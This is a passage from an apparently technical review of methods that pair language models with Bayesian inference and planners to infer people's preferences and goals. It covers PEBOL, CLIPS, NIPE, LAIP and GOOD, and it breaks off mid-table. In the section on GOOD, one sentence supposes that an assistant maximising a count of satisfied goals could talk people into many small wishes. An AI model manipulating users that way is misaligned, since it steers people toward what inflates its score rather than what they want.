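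These comparisons suggest that both halves of the design contribute, at least in one domain with small groups and a 2023 model. Handa and colleagues also asked participants to rank the ten topics, and the weights learned by OPEN's statistical half predicted their choices better than those rankings did. Researchers can inspect these weights and the spread around each one, which GATE's transcript does not provide.

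But when GPT-4 made the predictions, open-ended questions did far better than pairwise ones, including OPEN's own. Free answers evidently contained information that a choice between two options did not. OPEN cannot use such answers because it has no likelihood for them.

### A score for every item

A system can also hold beliefs about the items themselves while the language model finds new features as it goes. *Bayesian Optimization with LLM-Based Acquisition Functions for Natural Language Preference Elicitation* (Austin, Korikov and colleagues, 2024) does this with PEBOL, which keeps a separate belief about how much the user would like each film, restaurant or recipe, on a scale from 0 to 1. Each belief is a Beta distribution, defined by two running totals that both start at 1. The expected liking is the first total divided by the sum of the two.

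In each turn, PEBOL picks an item, usually one that is promising or still uncertain. GPT-3.5 extracts an aspect of at most three words from the item's description, such as "animated", and asks whether the user likes that aspect. A small model trained on textual entailment (whether one text implies another) then estimates the probability w that each item's description implies "animated" if the user said yes, or "not animated" if the user said no. PEBOL adds w to each item's first total and 1 − w to its second.

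If *The Lion King* scores 0.95 for "animated" and *Titanic* 0.05, one "yes" moves their expected liking from 0.50 each to 0.65 and 0.35. Treating the same scores as likelihoods when comparing the two films would give odds of 19 to 1 in favor of *The Lion King*. PEBOL averages its evidence, whereas Bayes' rule would multiply it, so a single wrong answer does little harm, but a decisive answer also has less effect.

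The averaging can make PEBOL's beliefs about an item more certain without any evidence. A score of 0.5 gives no evidence about whether the user likes the item, so it should leave the belief unchanged. Instead, PEBOL adds half a point to each total, which narrows the distribution around 0.5. After several irrelevant questions, it assigns a fairly high probability to the user being lukewarm about an item it has learned nothing about. The spread of PEBOL's beliefs is easy to inspect, but it partly reflects how many questions PEBOL has asked.

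Austin and colleagues tested PEBOL on users simulated by GPT-3.5, each of whom liked exactly one of 100 items. The score was 1 if that item ranked first in the recommendations, 1/2 if it ranked second, and so on, and 0 if it was not in the top ten. After ten questions, PEBOL averaged 0.27 on restaurants, while Gemini Pro, given the conversation and all the item descriptions, averaged 0.17. PEBOL averaged 0.18 on films and 0.17 on recipes, compared with 0.15 and 0.16 for Gemini Pro.

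Part of PEBOL's advantage on restaurants came from giving GPT-3.5 a list of the aspects it had already asked about, which isn't Bayesian inference. Without that list, PEBOL's average fell from 0.27 to 0.16.

### Letting people correct the weights

OPEN's example round raised the weights on politics and science together because it was unclear from one click which topic mattered. *From Weights to Words* (Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas, 2026) deals with this ambiguity by asking questions. A language model writes reasons for choosing either option in many pairs of films or moral dilemmas, then condenses the reasons into ten named dimensions, such as emotional depth or action intensity. It also compares options on each dimension. The method uses these comparisons to find a direction for each dimension in an embedding, which represents each option's text as a list of 4,096 numbers.

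A Bradley-Terry model then learns a person's ten weights from their choices. After each choice, the person sees three statements about what it seems to imply, for instance that they like emotionally deep films. Some participants could keep or remove each statement, and others could move it along a five-step scale from "prefer to skip" to "love". These answers set the centre of a bell-curve prior on the weights. The method reports only the best-fitting list of weights, so unlike OPEN it does not measure how uncertain those weights are.

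Wojtowicz and colleagues ran preregistered studies in which 450 people each made 20 choices about dilemmas and 449 each made 20 choices about films. The table shows the change in accuracy on choices not used for fitting.

| Comparison | Moral dilemmas | Films |
|---|---|---|
| Ten named dimensions instead of ten random ones | +8.1 points | +6.8 points |
| Adding keep-or-remove feedback | +4.5 points | −0.7 points |
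| Adding five-step feedback | +2.3 points | +2.6 points |

The named dimensions helped most, and they did so before anyone made corrections. Feedback was most useful after only a few choices, when the weights were still poorly determined. The gains from feedback also depend on how strongly it influences the model's estimates. The researchers chose that strength afterwards by cross-validation and found that the setting used during the study had given feedback too much influence.

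The feedback can count the same evidence twice, because the statements come from the choices the model is already learning from. If someone keeps every statement without reading it, they add no information, but the prior still moves towards what the choices suggested.

People's approval is also a poor guide to accuracy. For films, keep-or-remove feedback did not improve predictions, but participants still clearly preferred the summary of their tastes that it produced. People who can read the weights can object to them, but their corrections may still be wrong.

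### Keeping the language model away from the tally

OPEN beat GPT-4 at prediction, but a newer model might be able to read the statistics and make the decision itself. *Statistical Priors for Implicit Preferences* (Gan, Tang and Liu, 2026) tested this on a personal assistant that must choose among six tools for a request. Several coffee services could handle "order me a cappuccino", and only the user's past behaviour shows which one they prefer.

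In their design, a small local program chooses the tool. The better of its two versions is a bandit algorithm, which keeps an estimate and a margin of uncertainty for every tool and occasionally tries uncertain ones. The language model only sorts the request into one of ten domains and checks whether the user has named a tool. If the user asks for a cappuccino "from HouseBrew", that service overrides the user's habitual choice.

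Each run tested 50 simulated users over 500 requests each. When users' choices varied from one request to the next, making perfect prediction impossible, the design reached 47.3% accuracy with GPT-5.2. Accuracy was only 35.0% when GPT-5.2 was given the bandit's estimates as percentages and made the choice itself.

The researchers looked for the cause with a smaller model, Qwen3-30B. On ordinary requests, it chose a tool other than the top-ranked one between 61% and 87% of the time, depending on how they presented the statistics. It was right in 41% to 46% of cases when it followed the ranking and 12% to 17% when it did not. Even when told to follow the ranking with "no exceptions", it still departed from it 69% of the time. Newer models may follow such a rule more reliably, but a program that picks the largest number will follow it every time.

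Tracking uncertainty also helped in a test where every user's preferences changed abruptly halfway through. The bandit version ended at 41.6% accuracy, compared with 45.6% without the change. The other version, which uses a table of success rates and does no experimenting, fell from 42.2% to 29.6%.

The language model cannot rewrite the tally directly, but its output still affects the tally. GPT-5.2 labelled the domain correctly 94.5% of the time overall and 72.4% of the time for online shopping, and a wrong label records the result under the wrong domain. Overrides also count, so a user who asks for HouseBrew once, perhaps for a friend, gives it a perfect record in the success-rate table. This probably explains why adding overrides to the table lowered the correlation between learned and true preferences from about 0.40 to between 0.27 and 0.29 with all three language models tested. The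 correlation barely changed for the bandit, which also takes the text of the request into account.

### What the chosen features cannot express

Confining the language model to a narrow role lowers accuracy when the request itself contains the answer. Gan and colleagues rewrote the ordinary requests so that each described what was distinctive about the right tool without naming it. Qwen3-30B with no memory of the user then chose correctly 93.4% of the time, compared with 62.5% for the bandit design. The language model in the bandit design could have recognised the descriptions, but the design used it only to check whether the user had named a tool. Qwen3-30B overtook the bandit design when somewhere between a third and two thirds of the requests contained such hints.

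Fixed features lose information in a similar way. Li and colleagues point out that someone who enjoys tennis articles may want tournament news or help with their own serve. In OPEN, both kinds of article score high on sport. If a reader wants only the coaching, they will choose sport in some questions and reject it in others, so its weight will settle somewhere in the middle. Each further answer narrows the posterior around that middle value. Adding up weights also cannot represent someone who likes political satire but neither politics nor comedy on its own. Preferences of this kind made Mindermann and colleagues' program confidently wrong.

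Handa and colleagues suggest that a future version could look for new features when its uncertainty grows. In the tennis case the uncertainty shrinks, so the system would never start looking. A better sign that a feature is missing would be a run of choices that the settled weights fail to predict, similar to the low β in Bobu and colleagues' robot experiments.

*From Weights to Words* provides some evidence that a short list of features doesn't lose much on average. Its ten dimensions captured only about 15% of the variation among the embeddings of films or dilemmas, yet they predicted choices at least as well as the ten directions that capture the most variation. This is presumably because most differences between two films don't affect which one a person wants to watch. The list may still omit what matters to a particular viewer, such as one who cares only about the composer, and that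 viewer can regrade the statements on the screen but cannot add one.

The natural remedy is to let people say what is missing in their own words, but Lin and colleagues needed thousands of example remarks to learn a likelihood for sentences about only eight flight features.

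## Inferring goals from actions and instructions by joining language models to planners

A general-purpose language model has learned from enough text to judge how likely a sentence is in a new domain, given a handful of examples. This removes most of the data collection that Lin and colleagues needed. Planning programs have long reliably solved a different kind of problem, such as working out how someone would cross a maze to reach a locked room. *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* (Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues, 2024) combines the two in CLIPS, an assistant that infers a person's goal from their actions and instructions.

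### A planner for the actions, a language model for the words

One of the test settings is a grid world of coloured gems, keys and locked doors. A person wants one of four gems. A robot can help by fetching keys or unlocking doors, and each door opens only with a key of its own colour. CLIPS assumes that the person has a joint plan π for both of them to reach the goal g, follows it, and sometimes says part of it aloud. The posterior is then

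P(g | actions, instruction) ∝ P(g) · P(u | π) · ∏ P(aₜ | sₜ, π)

where u is the instruction, aₜ is the person's action at step t, and sₜ is the state of the maze at that moment. The prior P(g) is uniform. The planner supplies the action term by estimating, for each goal, what every possible next step would cost. The Boltzmann-rational model turns these costs into probabilities, so a step away from a gem is improbable for someone who wants it. CLIPS doesn't fix the rationality parameter β in advance but infers it along with the goal.

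The instruction term needs an intermediate step because the language model has no view of the maze. CLIPS runs the plan forward, keeps the important actions, such as handing over a key, and writes a random selection of them as a formal command c. One command might amount to "you hand me key 2, and key 2 is red". The prompt shows the language model a few commands paired with English sentences. Its token probabilities for the person's actual words, given the command, supply P(u | c). Several commands could lie behind the same words, so CLIPS adds them up:

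P(u | π) = Σ P(u | c) · P(c | π)

Conventional code computes everything else in the posterior. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues used two older OpenAI models trained only to predict text, because these spread their probability over more wordings. If a model put nearly all its probability on one phrasing, its scores for other wordings might be weak evidence about the goal.

Suppose a person takes two steps to the right and says, "Can you pass me the red key?" There are several red keys. The yellow gem is behind a red door on the right, the blue gem behind a red door on the left, and the green gem behind a blue door on the right. This example uses invented numbers and omits a fourth gem. Under the plan for the yellow gem, a command that mentions only the key and a longer one that also mentions the door each have probability 0.5. The language model gives the person's sentence a probability of 0.02 after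 the first command and 0.002 after the second, so the instruction term is 0.5 × 0.02 + 0.5 × 0.002 = 0.011. The plan for the blue gem uses a different red key, but the same words describe both keys, so its instruction term is the same.

| Gem | Prior | Two steps right | "Can you pass me the red key?" | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yellow | 0.33 | 0.40 | 0.011 | 0.88 |
| blue | 0.33 | 0.05 | 0.011 | 0.11 |
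| green | 0.33 | 0.40 | 0.0001 | 0.01 |

Yellow and green would be tied at 47% based on the steps alone, as would yellow and blue at about 50% based on the words alone. Combining the steps and words raises yellow to 88%, and the key can then be inferred from the gem. Lin and colleagues averaged their two terms, but CLIPS multiplies its two, so either kind of evidence can almost rule out a goal by itself.

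The product includes the person's actions but not the robot's, although the joint plan covers both. The robot chose its own actions, so it learns nothing about the person's goal from them. If it had stood still so far and treated that as evidence, it would favour goals for which the person needs no help, and so it would stay idle. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that earlier work on cooperative inference made this mistake. An outside observer, however, may use both agents' actions.

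### Helping before the goal is certain

CLIPS then picks the action with the lowest expected cost. For each goal, the planner estimates the total cost of reaching it if the robot takes a given action now, and CLIPS averages these costs, weighting each by the goal's posterior probability. Suppose the total is 10 steps if the person wants yellow, 18 if blue and 14 if green when the robot fetches the red key on the right, and 20, 9 and 15 when it fetches the one on the left. With the posterior above, the expected totals are about 11 and 19, so the robot fetches the key on the right.

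The averaging matters more when the goal is still in doubt. In one test problem, the person asks the robot to unlock a red door, but there are two red doors. Only one leads to both the blue and the green gem, so CLIPS unlocks that one, which helps whichever of the two gems the person wants. In another, the person asks for one red key but needs two to reach the red gem, and the robot picks up both.

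This rule gives no value to finding out what the goal is, because the costs it averages come from plans that each take the goal as known. The robot will not ask "which red key?", even when asking would be easy and a mistake would be serious. *CEMIR vs. FISER* (2026) identifies the same limit across this whole line of work, from Bayesian goal inference to language-model pipelines, where methods resolve ambiguity only by reasoning about the actions and words they already have. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest planning ahead over possible beliefs, so that the assistant can choose actions, and eventually questions, for what they reveal about the goal.

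### What the combination added

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues tested CLIPS on 30 problems in the gem game and 25 in VirtualHome, a simulated household with between 6 and 12 possible tasks. In one household problem, the person puts three plates on the table and says, "Could you get the forks and knives?", so the assistant must work out that three of each are needed. The comparison systems included versions of CLIPS that used only the actions or only the instruction, and a "literal" assistant that used a language model to interpret the instruction without considering the person's actions or goal. For the gem game, they also tested GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that accepts images, and 100 people, who each saw 15 problems.

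In the table, precision is the share of chosen forms of help that were optimal, and recall is the share of optimal forms that were chosen.

| Method | True goal, gems | Precision / recall, gems | True goal, household | Precision / recall, household |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIPS | 0.74 | 0.97 / 0.97 | 0.63 | 0.87 / 1.00 |
| Instruction only | 0.55 | 0.90 / 0.83 | 0.37 | 0.59 / 0.96 |
| Actions only | 0.31 | 0.43 / 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.61 / 0.84 |
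| Literal assistant | – | 0.65 / 0.54 | – | 0.64 / 0.70 |
| GPT-4V | 0.29 | 0.39 / 0.26 | – | – |
| People | 0.67 | 0.83 / 0.85 | – | – |

The "true goal" columns give the average probability assigned to the person's actual goal. An average of 1 was impossible because some problems do not contain enough information to determine the goal. For the literal assistant in the gem game, the table shows the better of two versions. This version satisfies the instruction in the most efficient way, while the other picks any matching key or door at random. In both settings, the other automated assistants' plans were 1.26 to 1.68 times as long as those of CLIPS.

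GPT-4V did barely better than the 0.25 expected from guessing among four gems. It had only the rules, the instruction and the final frame of each animation, and it gave one answer per problem, so this result is weak evidence of what newer models can do. Comparing CLIPS with its reduced versions is more informative because they share a planner and a language model. This comparison shows that the gain came from using both actions and instructions as evidence.

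The test still favoured CLIPS in some ways. The researchers designed the problems themselves, and while the robot helped, a program played the person by following a joint plan to the true goal. CLIPS also considered every possible goal and command, which becomes infeasible when there are many.

*Inferring the Goals of Communicating Agents from Actions and Instructions* (Ying, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2023), an earlier paper by some of the same researchers, addressed an easier task. It modelled an outside observer who watches a person and a robot cooperate and infers which gem they are after. GPT-3 supplied the probability of the person's instruction given the important actions in the plan, and a planner supplied the probabilities of both agents' moves. The model also treated the decision to speak as evidence, assuming that a person speaks with probability 0.95 if their plan needs the robot's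 help and 0.05 if it doesn't. A request to unlock the blue door therefore counts strongly against a gem that the person could walk to without help.

Across 20 animated scenes, the model's probabilities correlated at 0.96 with the average judgements of people who saw the same scenes and instructions. When the model did not use the instructions, the correlation fell to 0.87.

### A language model as the source of the prior

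CLIPS uses a uniform prior over goals, which is harmless when the goals are four gems but unhelpful in a real kitchen, where people make tea far more often than they polish the kettle. In *Language Models as Informative Goal Priors in a Bayesian Theory of Mind*, Zhi-Xuan, Lunis and colleagues (2023) instead used a language model to supply the prior, P(g), from a description of the situation, and still used inverse planning to interpret the actions. They report that these priors were usefully informative compared with a baseline based only on the structure of the goals, but they published only an abstract, which gives no figures.

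The language model in this design also proposes which goals to consider, so the hypotheses need not be written by hand. But the system must keep proposing goals separate from assigning their prior probabilities. Suppose the model proposes "make tea" in eight samples out of ten and "polish the kettle" in two. Those frequencies already reflect the prior. If the system also multiplied each sample by the model's probability for that goal, 0.8 or 0.2, it would count the prior twice and start with odds of 16 to 1 instead of 4 to 1. The standard correction divides each sample's weight by the probability of proposing that goal.

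A good prior over goals matters most when there is little evidence, which is also when a helpful assistant would ideally act. But this is when the prior is most likely to make the assistant mistake a person's unusual goal for a common one.

### Writing the planner's world from a description

Someone still has to program the maze, its rules and the possible actions before a planner can work out anything. *The Neuro-Symbolic Inverse Planning Engine (NIPE)* (Ying, Collins and colleagues, 2023) uses GPT-3.5 to write this code. GPT-3.5 is given a short English story about a game show in which Alice is trying to reach one of several trophies, and it translates the story into code that specifies the map, the rules and Alice's actions. A hand-written prior makes each trophy's probability inversely proportional to the cost of reaching it, and a planner with a Boltzmann-rational model supplies the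 likelihood of Alice's actions, so none of the probabilities in Bayes' rule come from GPT-3.5.

In one story, the gold trophy is 2 steps east of Alice, the silver 3 steps south and the bronze 5 steps south. Alice walks 4 steps south. The prior is 48% for gold, 32% for silver and 19% for bronze. If β = 1 and Alice is on open ground with four possible moves, plus an action for picking up a trophy, each step south has probability 0.71 for someone heading to bronze. The first three steps have the same probability for someone heading to silver, but the fourth, which takes Alice past the silver trophy, has probability 0.09. The posterior is then 83% for bronze, 17% for silver and almost 0% for gold. People also strongly favoured bronze, but GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, when asked directly, favoured silver.

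The researchers compared NIPE's probabilities with ratings from 46 people on 18 stories. The correlation with the average ratings was 0.93, against 0.66 for GPT-4 and 0.10 for GPT-3.5 alone. The gap was largest on stories with the unusual rule that a key opens only doors of a different colour. On these, GPT-4's answers had almost no correlation with people's, and GPT-3.5's correlation was negative. Once the rule is in the code, a planner applies it without any bias towards matching colours.

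*Language-Informed Synthesis of Rational Agent Models* (Ying, Truong and colleagues, 2025) extended the idea to pictures and a wider range of questions. In its system, LIRAS, Gemini 2.0 Flash writes the rules of the environment and reads each picture one grid cell at a time. It also writes the model of the person, including the possible goals, beliefs and costs, and what the person can see. The language model therefore provides the hypotheses, which have a uniform prior, and a planner again computes the likelihood of each action.

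LIRAS's answers correlated with average human judgements at between 0.74 and 0.87 on nine measures, such as which food truck a student prefers or how tiring an astronaut finds a type of terrain. In an ablation, Gemini wrote the same code but answered the questions itself instead of running the Bayesian calculation, and the correlations fell to between −0.11 and 0.57. A correct description of the problem was evidently not enough for this model. OpenAI's o3, a stronger reasoning model from 2025, did much better than Gemini did in the ablation, without the code or the Bayesian calculation. It scored slightly higher than LIRAS on three of the nine measures, including a two-player version of the gem game, but much lower on most of the food-truck and astronaut questions.

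Both systems reject code that fails to run and ask the language model to try again, but this does not catch code that runs and describes the wrong world. For example, a program in which keys open doors of the same colour will still run when the actual game has no such rule, and the planner will then compute exact likelihoods for the wrong game. LIRAS also uses a single translation per problem, so its posterior does not account for uncertainty about the translation. The researchers justify this by noting that their fully specified problems left little room for variation. They acknowledge that LIRAS needs an explicit list of actions and rules, whereas people usually fill these in from common sense.

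### Likelihoods without a planner

A shared office has no formal rules that could be turned into a planning problem. In *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning*, Gelpí, Xue and Cunningham (2025) instead used a language model to estimate the action likelihoods, without a planner. In their system, LAIP, the model first writes 20 hypotheses about a person's preferences, optionally with prior probabilities. At each step, a separate request for each hypothesis has the model reason about what someone with those preferences would do and then give a probability for each available action. Ordinary code rescales these numbers to sum to 1 and applies Bayes' rule.

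In the main test, a person walks past a Chinese restaurant until they can see whether a Japanese one is open, then turns back and eats Chinese food. If the Japanese restaurant was closed, the person probably prefers Japanese food, then Chinese, then Mexican. LAIP with GPT-4o gave this ranking a posterior probability of 48%, compared with 1% when GPT-4o was asked for the posterior directly. If the Japanese restaurant was open, a person with that ranking would have had no reason to turn back, and LAIP gave the ranking 0.3%.

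Gelpí and colleagues compared LAIP with an exact Bayesian program that used a hand-written model of the diner, not with human judgments or a real person's preferences. Over ten routes, LAIP with GPT-4o had a correlation of 0.94 with the exact program. The correlation was 0.97 when GPT-4o also did the final calculation from likelihoods it had produced separately, but only 0.22 when it gave the posterior in a single step. For GPT-4o, splitting up the problem mattered much more than doing the arithmetic outside the model. For smaller models, the arithmetic mattered too. Gemma 2's correlation was 0.68 with outside arithmetic and −0.06 without it.

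Freely described actions also cause difficulty, because a person's action may not be among those the model scored. In a test with an office worker, Alice, LAIP generated six possible lunches at each step and used cosine similarity to measure how close each was in meaning to her actual choice. It then converted the similarities into weights with an exponential formula. LAIP gave 37% posterior probability to two of Alice's true preferences, Thai and Indian food, compared with 5% when GPT-4o gave the posterior directly. LAIP had correctly treated the plain meal Alice chose when sick as weak evidence of her preferences.

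But similarity is a poor substitute for probability. Suppose one of the six lunches matches Alice's choice with similarity 0.9 and the others score 0.3. The weights are then 27% for the match and 15% for each of the others. If one hypothesis gives the matching lunch a probability of 0.6 and another gives it 0.1, the evidence should favour the first by 6 to 1. Averaging the likelihoods with these weights reduces the ratio to about 1.4 to 1, so the posterior moves too slowly even if the language model's likelihoods are accurate.

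*AutoToM* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) uses the language model for still more of the steps. GPT-4o proposes the possible goals, beliefs and observations, and estimates every conditional probability that connects them, such as the chance of an action given a belief and a goal. It also proposes which of these variables to include. If the answer remains too uncertain, AutoToM adds variables or looks further back in time. In one story, a florist arranges roses without having seen a monkey damage them. The first model left out the florist's actions and gave a 50% probability that the florist believed the roses were fresh. Adding the actions and the goal of making a beautiful bouquet raised this to 97%.

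AutoToM's rule for accepting a model favors certainty and applies a small penalty for each variable. With two possible answers and two hidden variables in the model, AutoToM stops as soon as one answer reaches a probability of about 64%. Stopping early saves computation, but the first model to give a confident answer may be wrong, and AutoToM can miss evidence from earlier steps that would have reversed the answer.

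AutoToM answered 80.9% of questions correctly across five benchmarks when it could stop early, and 78.0% when it always used the full history. GPT-4o alone scored 63.4%. Zhang and colleagues attribute the drop with full history to distracting information. With correct likelihoods, irrelevant steps would cancel out and extra evidence would not hurt on average, so the drop also suggests that errors in GPT-4o's estimates accumulate. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that these estimates can be inaccurate when several hypotheses are similar.

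In *Structured LLM Reasoning for Zero-Shot Human–Robot Coordination Under Hidden Goals* (2026), a language model generates plausible actions for each candidate goal and compares them with what the person did, which avoids computing an optimal plan for every goal. *MindZero* (2026) describes a model trained to output the hypotheses and their posterior probabilities without an explicit Bayesian step.

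### Agreement with people and being right

NIPE and LIRAS were scored only on how closely they matched human judges. The LIRAS paper defends this by arguing that probabilistic social reasoning has no "ground-truth" answer. This argument has some merit, since a few steps through a maze may leave two goals equally plausible, and a judge who says so is not wrong even if the person turns out to want one of them. Human judges are also a sensible standard for interpreting instructions, because people choose their words expecting a human listener.

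Human judges can be wrong about a person's goal. MMToM-QA, a benchmark in which someone searches an apartment for an object, has a correct answer to every question. People answered 74.0% of its goal questions correctly, so a system that copied them perfectly would be wrong about a quarter of the time. LAIP, using GPT-4, answered 67.5% correctly, but it made different errors from people. It scored 80% against people's 65% when the character's beliefs had been updated during the search, and 47% against their 77% when the character held a false belief.

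CLIPS reported both agreement with human ratings and accuracy. In the gem game, its goal probabilities had a correlation of 0.93 with the average human rating. It gave the true goal a probability of 0.74, while people gave it 0.67, so matching the human average exactly would have lowered its accuracy score.

A high correlation can also hide badly scaled probabilities. Suppose people on average give three gems probabilities of 0.80, 0.15 and 0.05, and a model gives them 0.52, 0.26 and 0.22. The correlation is a perfect 1, because each of the model's numbers is 0.2 plus 0.4 times the human one, but an assistant that relied on the model would hesitate where people would act. Averaging the human judgments can also distort them. If half the judges are certain of yellow and half are certain of blue, the average is an even split, which none of them believes.

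Measuring the probability given to the true goal avoids these problems but rewards overconfidence. If the evidence supports yellow at 60% and blue at 40%, a model that reports those probabilities scores 0.52 on average, while a model that always gives yellow 100% scores 0.60. The Brier score, which averages the squared errors over all the goals, does not have this flaw. Ying, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reported both measures. After the instruction but before any movement, their model gave the true goal 0.64 and people gave it 0.51. The Brier scores were much closer, at 0.09 for the model and 0.10 for people (lower is better), so much of the model's apparent advantage was probably extra confidence.

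Fitting a model to human judges makes the two standards harder to separate. The same researchers chose the amount of randomness in their planner to maximise correlation with people's judgments, which fits the likelihood to how observers expect others to act rather than how they actually act. Nobody could have checked the difference in these studies, because the observed agents were characters whose routes came from planning programs, story templates or the researchers themselves. Most of these characters moved sensibly towards their goals, as the Boltzmann-rational model assumes, so systematic human mistakes could have little effect on the scores.

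## Inferring goals from open conversation

A planning program can do little with a shopper's request for "nothing too sweet, please," because it has no mapping from wishes to sentences. GOOD (GOals from Open-ended Dialogue), a system developed at MIT, keeps its hypotheses about a person's goals as plain sentences and adds or removes them as the conversation goes on. The first of its two versions, described in Rachel Ma's master's thesis of February 2025, applies Bayes' rule with a likelihood computed from a language model's token probabilities. The second drops the likelihood and has a language model judge hypotheses against each other in pairs.

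### Assistance games with goals that come and go

Both versions address an assistance game. *AssistanceZero*, by Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, describes this as a two-player game between a user and an assistant that cannot observe the user's goal. Both players share a reward function that depends on that goal. In the simplest form, the goal never changes and both players can see everything else, so the assistant is uncertain only about what the user wants. The reward is 1 for outcomes that satisfy the goal and 0 for the rest. The best assistant asks questions as long as the answers are worth the effort of asking, and then acts.

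The number of possible goals can be enormous. Laidlaw and colleagues use a Minecraft game with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ of them. But in a typical assistance game a designer still has to specify the set in advance. Ma, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *Open-Universe Assistance Games*, remove this requirement by borrowing from planning problems with an unknown number of objects. A robot that doesn't know what a shop stocks can represent the stock as a set that grows whenever it finds a new product. The paper represents a person's goals in the same way. The state of the game at time t is

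(sₜ, {g₁, g₂, …}ₜ)

where sₜ is the contents of the cart and the braces hold whatever goals the person has at that moment. The reward is the number of those goals that the cart satisfies.

In the paper's example, a shopper starts with the single goal "buy cake ingredients". After some questions, the goals are "buy vanilla cake ingredients for 12" and "don't buy dairy". Once an item is in the cart, buying it is no longer a goal.

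Bayes' rule makes probabilities sum to 1 because it assumes that exactly one hypothesis is true, but the shopper can want both to buy a vanilla cake and to avoid dairy. Each hypothesis must therefore be a complete set of goals, or each goal needs its own yes-or-no probability. The first version of GOOD divides probability among single goals, and the second divides it among sets of goals.

Counting satisfied goals is also a crude reward. An allergy has the same weight as a wish for sprinkles, and splitting one wish into two sentences doubles its weight. The assistant's actions can also affect which goals the person has next, so an assistant that maximised the count could raise it by talking people into many small, easy wishes. GOOD doesn't explicitly maximise any reward, since it leaves the choice of actions to a language model. Ma and colleagues say future experiments should examine persuasion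 by the assistant.

### A likelihood from role-play

In the first version, each round begins with a question from the assistant and a remark from the person. GOOD scores how well each goal on its list fits the remark. If none fits well enough, a language model proposes more goals. The model also removes goals that look irrelevant or unsafe, and GOOD drops any goal that has ranked last for too many rounds. GOOD then scores the revised list and passes the top few goals to another language model, which searches the shop's inventory or changes the cart. This repeats until the person is satisfied or 20 rounds have passed.

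The score is a role-play likelihood. GOOD tells a language model to role-play as a person who wants goal g, gives it the conversation so far, and reads off the probability of each token in the remark. Adding the logarithms gives the log-probability of the whole remark:

log π(u, g) = Σ log p(token i | goal g, conversation, earlier tokens)

Suppose the remark is "something sweet". Using invented numbers, the model prompted with the goal of getting cocoa gives "something" a probability of 0.10 and then "sweet" 0.30, so the remark has probability 0.03. With the goal of getting noodles, the probabilities are 0.10 and 0.02, so the remark has probability 0.002. The remark favours cocoa by 15 to 1, entirely because of the word "sweet".

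GOOD needs an open-weight model for this step because it has to score words that the person chose, and a closed model's service typically returns probabilities only for words that the model generated. Ma and colleagues describe the calculation as a sum of "logits", the raw scores from which a model computes its probabilities. Turning a logit into a log-probability requires subtracting a term that sums over the whole vocabulary. That term depends on the goal in the prompt, so leaving it out would distort the comparison between goals.

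Including the conversation in the prompt helps GOOD avoid counting repeated evidence twice. A model that has already read "something sweet" will give "sugary" a fairly high probability under any goal, so the second remark moves the posterior only slightly. For this to work, GOOD has to multiply the scores from all the rounds. The published pseudocode passes the goals, the latest question and remark, and the conversation to the update, but not the previous round's probabilities, so taken literally, it starts every round with equal probabilities. Suppose a shopper mentions a nut allergy in round two and asks in round five whether the cake will feed twelve. The question about size is about equally probable whether the shopper wants an almond cake or a lemon cake, so the scores in round five would no longer count the allergy against the almond cake. Only the separate removal step, in which a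 model rereads the conversation, might still rule out the almond cake.

### A posterior under the name of a likelihood

The formula that Ma and colleagues give for the likelihood contains one more step:

P(u | g) = π(u, g) / Σ π(u, g′)

The sum runs over the goals on the list. With the likelihoods from the first shopping example, 0.20 for cocoa and 0.02 for noodles, the formula gives 0.91 and 0.09. These results are posterior probabilities under a uniform prior rather than likelihoods, because they sum to 1 over the goals for a single remark, whereas likelihoods sum to 1 over everything that a person with one goal might say.

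Putting them into Bayes' rule as if they were likelihoods doesn't change the result. With the prior of 40% for cocoa and 60% for noodles, the products are 0.364 and 0.055, so the probability of cocoa is again 87%. The divisor, 0.22, cancels because it is the same for both goals, whereas the normalising constant in inverse reward design differs between candidates.

However, the extra division hides how well the goals fit the remark, and so hides a sign that the list is missing a goal. Cocoa would still get 0.91 if cocoa customers made the remark twice in a million conversations and noodle customers made it twice in ten million.

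### Small errors over many words

Only one word in "something sweet" was evidence about the goal. A longer remark may contain one or two such words among 20. On the others, the model's probabilities should be nearly the same whichever goal it is given, but they won't be exactly the same. Suppose every token is off by 0.3 nats (units of log-probability) in favour of one goal. That is a factor of about 1.35, such as giving a word a probability of 0.27 instead of 0.20. Over 20 tokens the error adds up to 6 nats, or odds of e⁶, about 400 to 1. An assistant that began with even odds would become 99.8% sure of a goal from these errors alone.

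Errors in random directions would typically add up to only about 0.3 × √20, or 1.3 nats, which is odds of about 4 to 1. A bias that lasts through a whole remark would do far more damage, and differences in the wording of the goals could plausibly cause one. For example, the goal "Purchase gluten-free dessert ingredients" may suggest a formal speaker, so the model would give a slightly lower probability to each word of a chatty remark. Kim and Kang's experiment gives some reason to expect this, because the score of a fixed answer changed greatly with the text before it.

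Dividing the sum by the number of tokens would keep such errors small but would also shrink the real evidence. If one word in a 20-token remark favours cocoa by 15 to 1 and the rest are neutral, the averaged score favours cocoa by only 1.15 to 1.

Short answers leave less room for errors to build up. For a game of Twenty Questions, Filbry and colleagues told a model that it was the answerer and had chosen a particular entity, then obtained probabilities for "Yes" and "No". They took these from the token probabilities of ordinary models and asked reasoning models to state them. Only these two answers are possible, so each entity gets a proper likelihood. They also discarded any entity for which the observed answer had a probability of 0.2 or less. This keeps the list short, but a single misjudgement by the model can permanently remove the right entity. With a probability of 0.2, Bayes' rule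 would only have cut that entity's odds by a factor of four relative to an entity for which the same answer had a probability of 0.8.

*Adaptive Querying with AI Persona Priors* (2026) takes a similar approach to people, using a fixed list of written personas as its hypotheses about a user. For each persona, a language model gives the probability of each possible answer to a question. Because the list is finite, a program can compute the posterior exactly. The method assumes that each new user resembles one of the personas or a mixture of several.

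### The Unspecified Goal

GOOD starts without a representative list of goals, so it needs a way to detect when the person's goal isn't on its list. The first version adds a hypothesis called the "Unspecified Goal", whose prompt has the model role-play as a human without specifying what the human wants. If this hypothesis scores highest, GOOD requests new goals.

Ma and colleagues give the example of a shopper who says "I'd like something refreshing" when the list contains only cocoa and noodles. The table adds invented probabilities and two invented proposals.

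| Hypothesis | Probability of the remark | First scoring | After new proposals |
|---|---|---|---|
| wants cocoa | 0.001 | 18% | 2% |
| wants noodles | 0.0005 | 9% | 1% |
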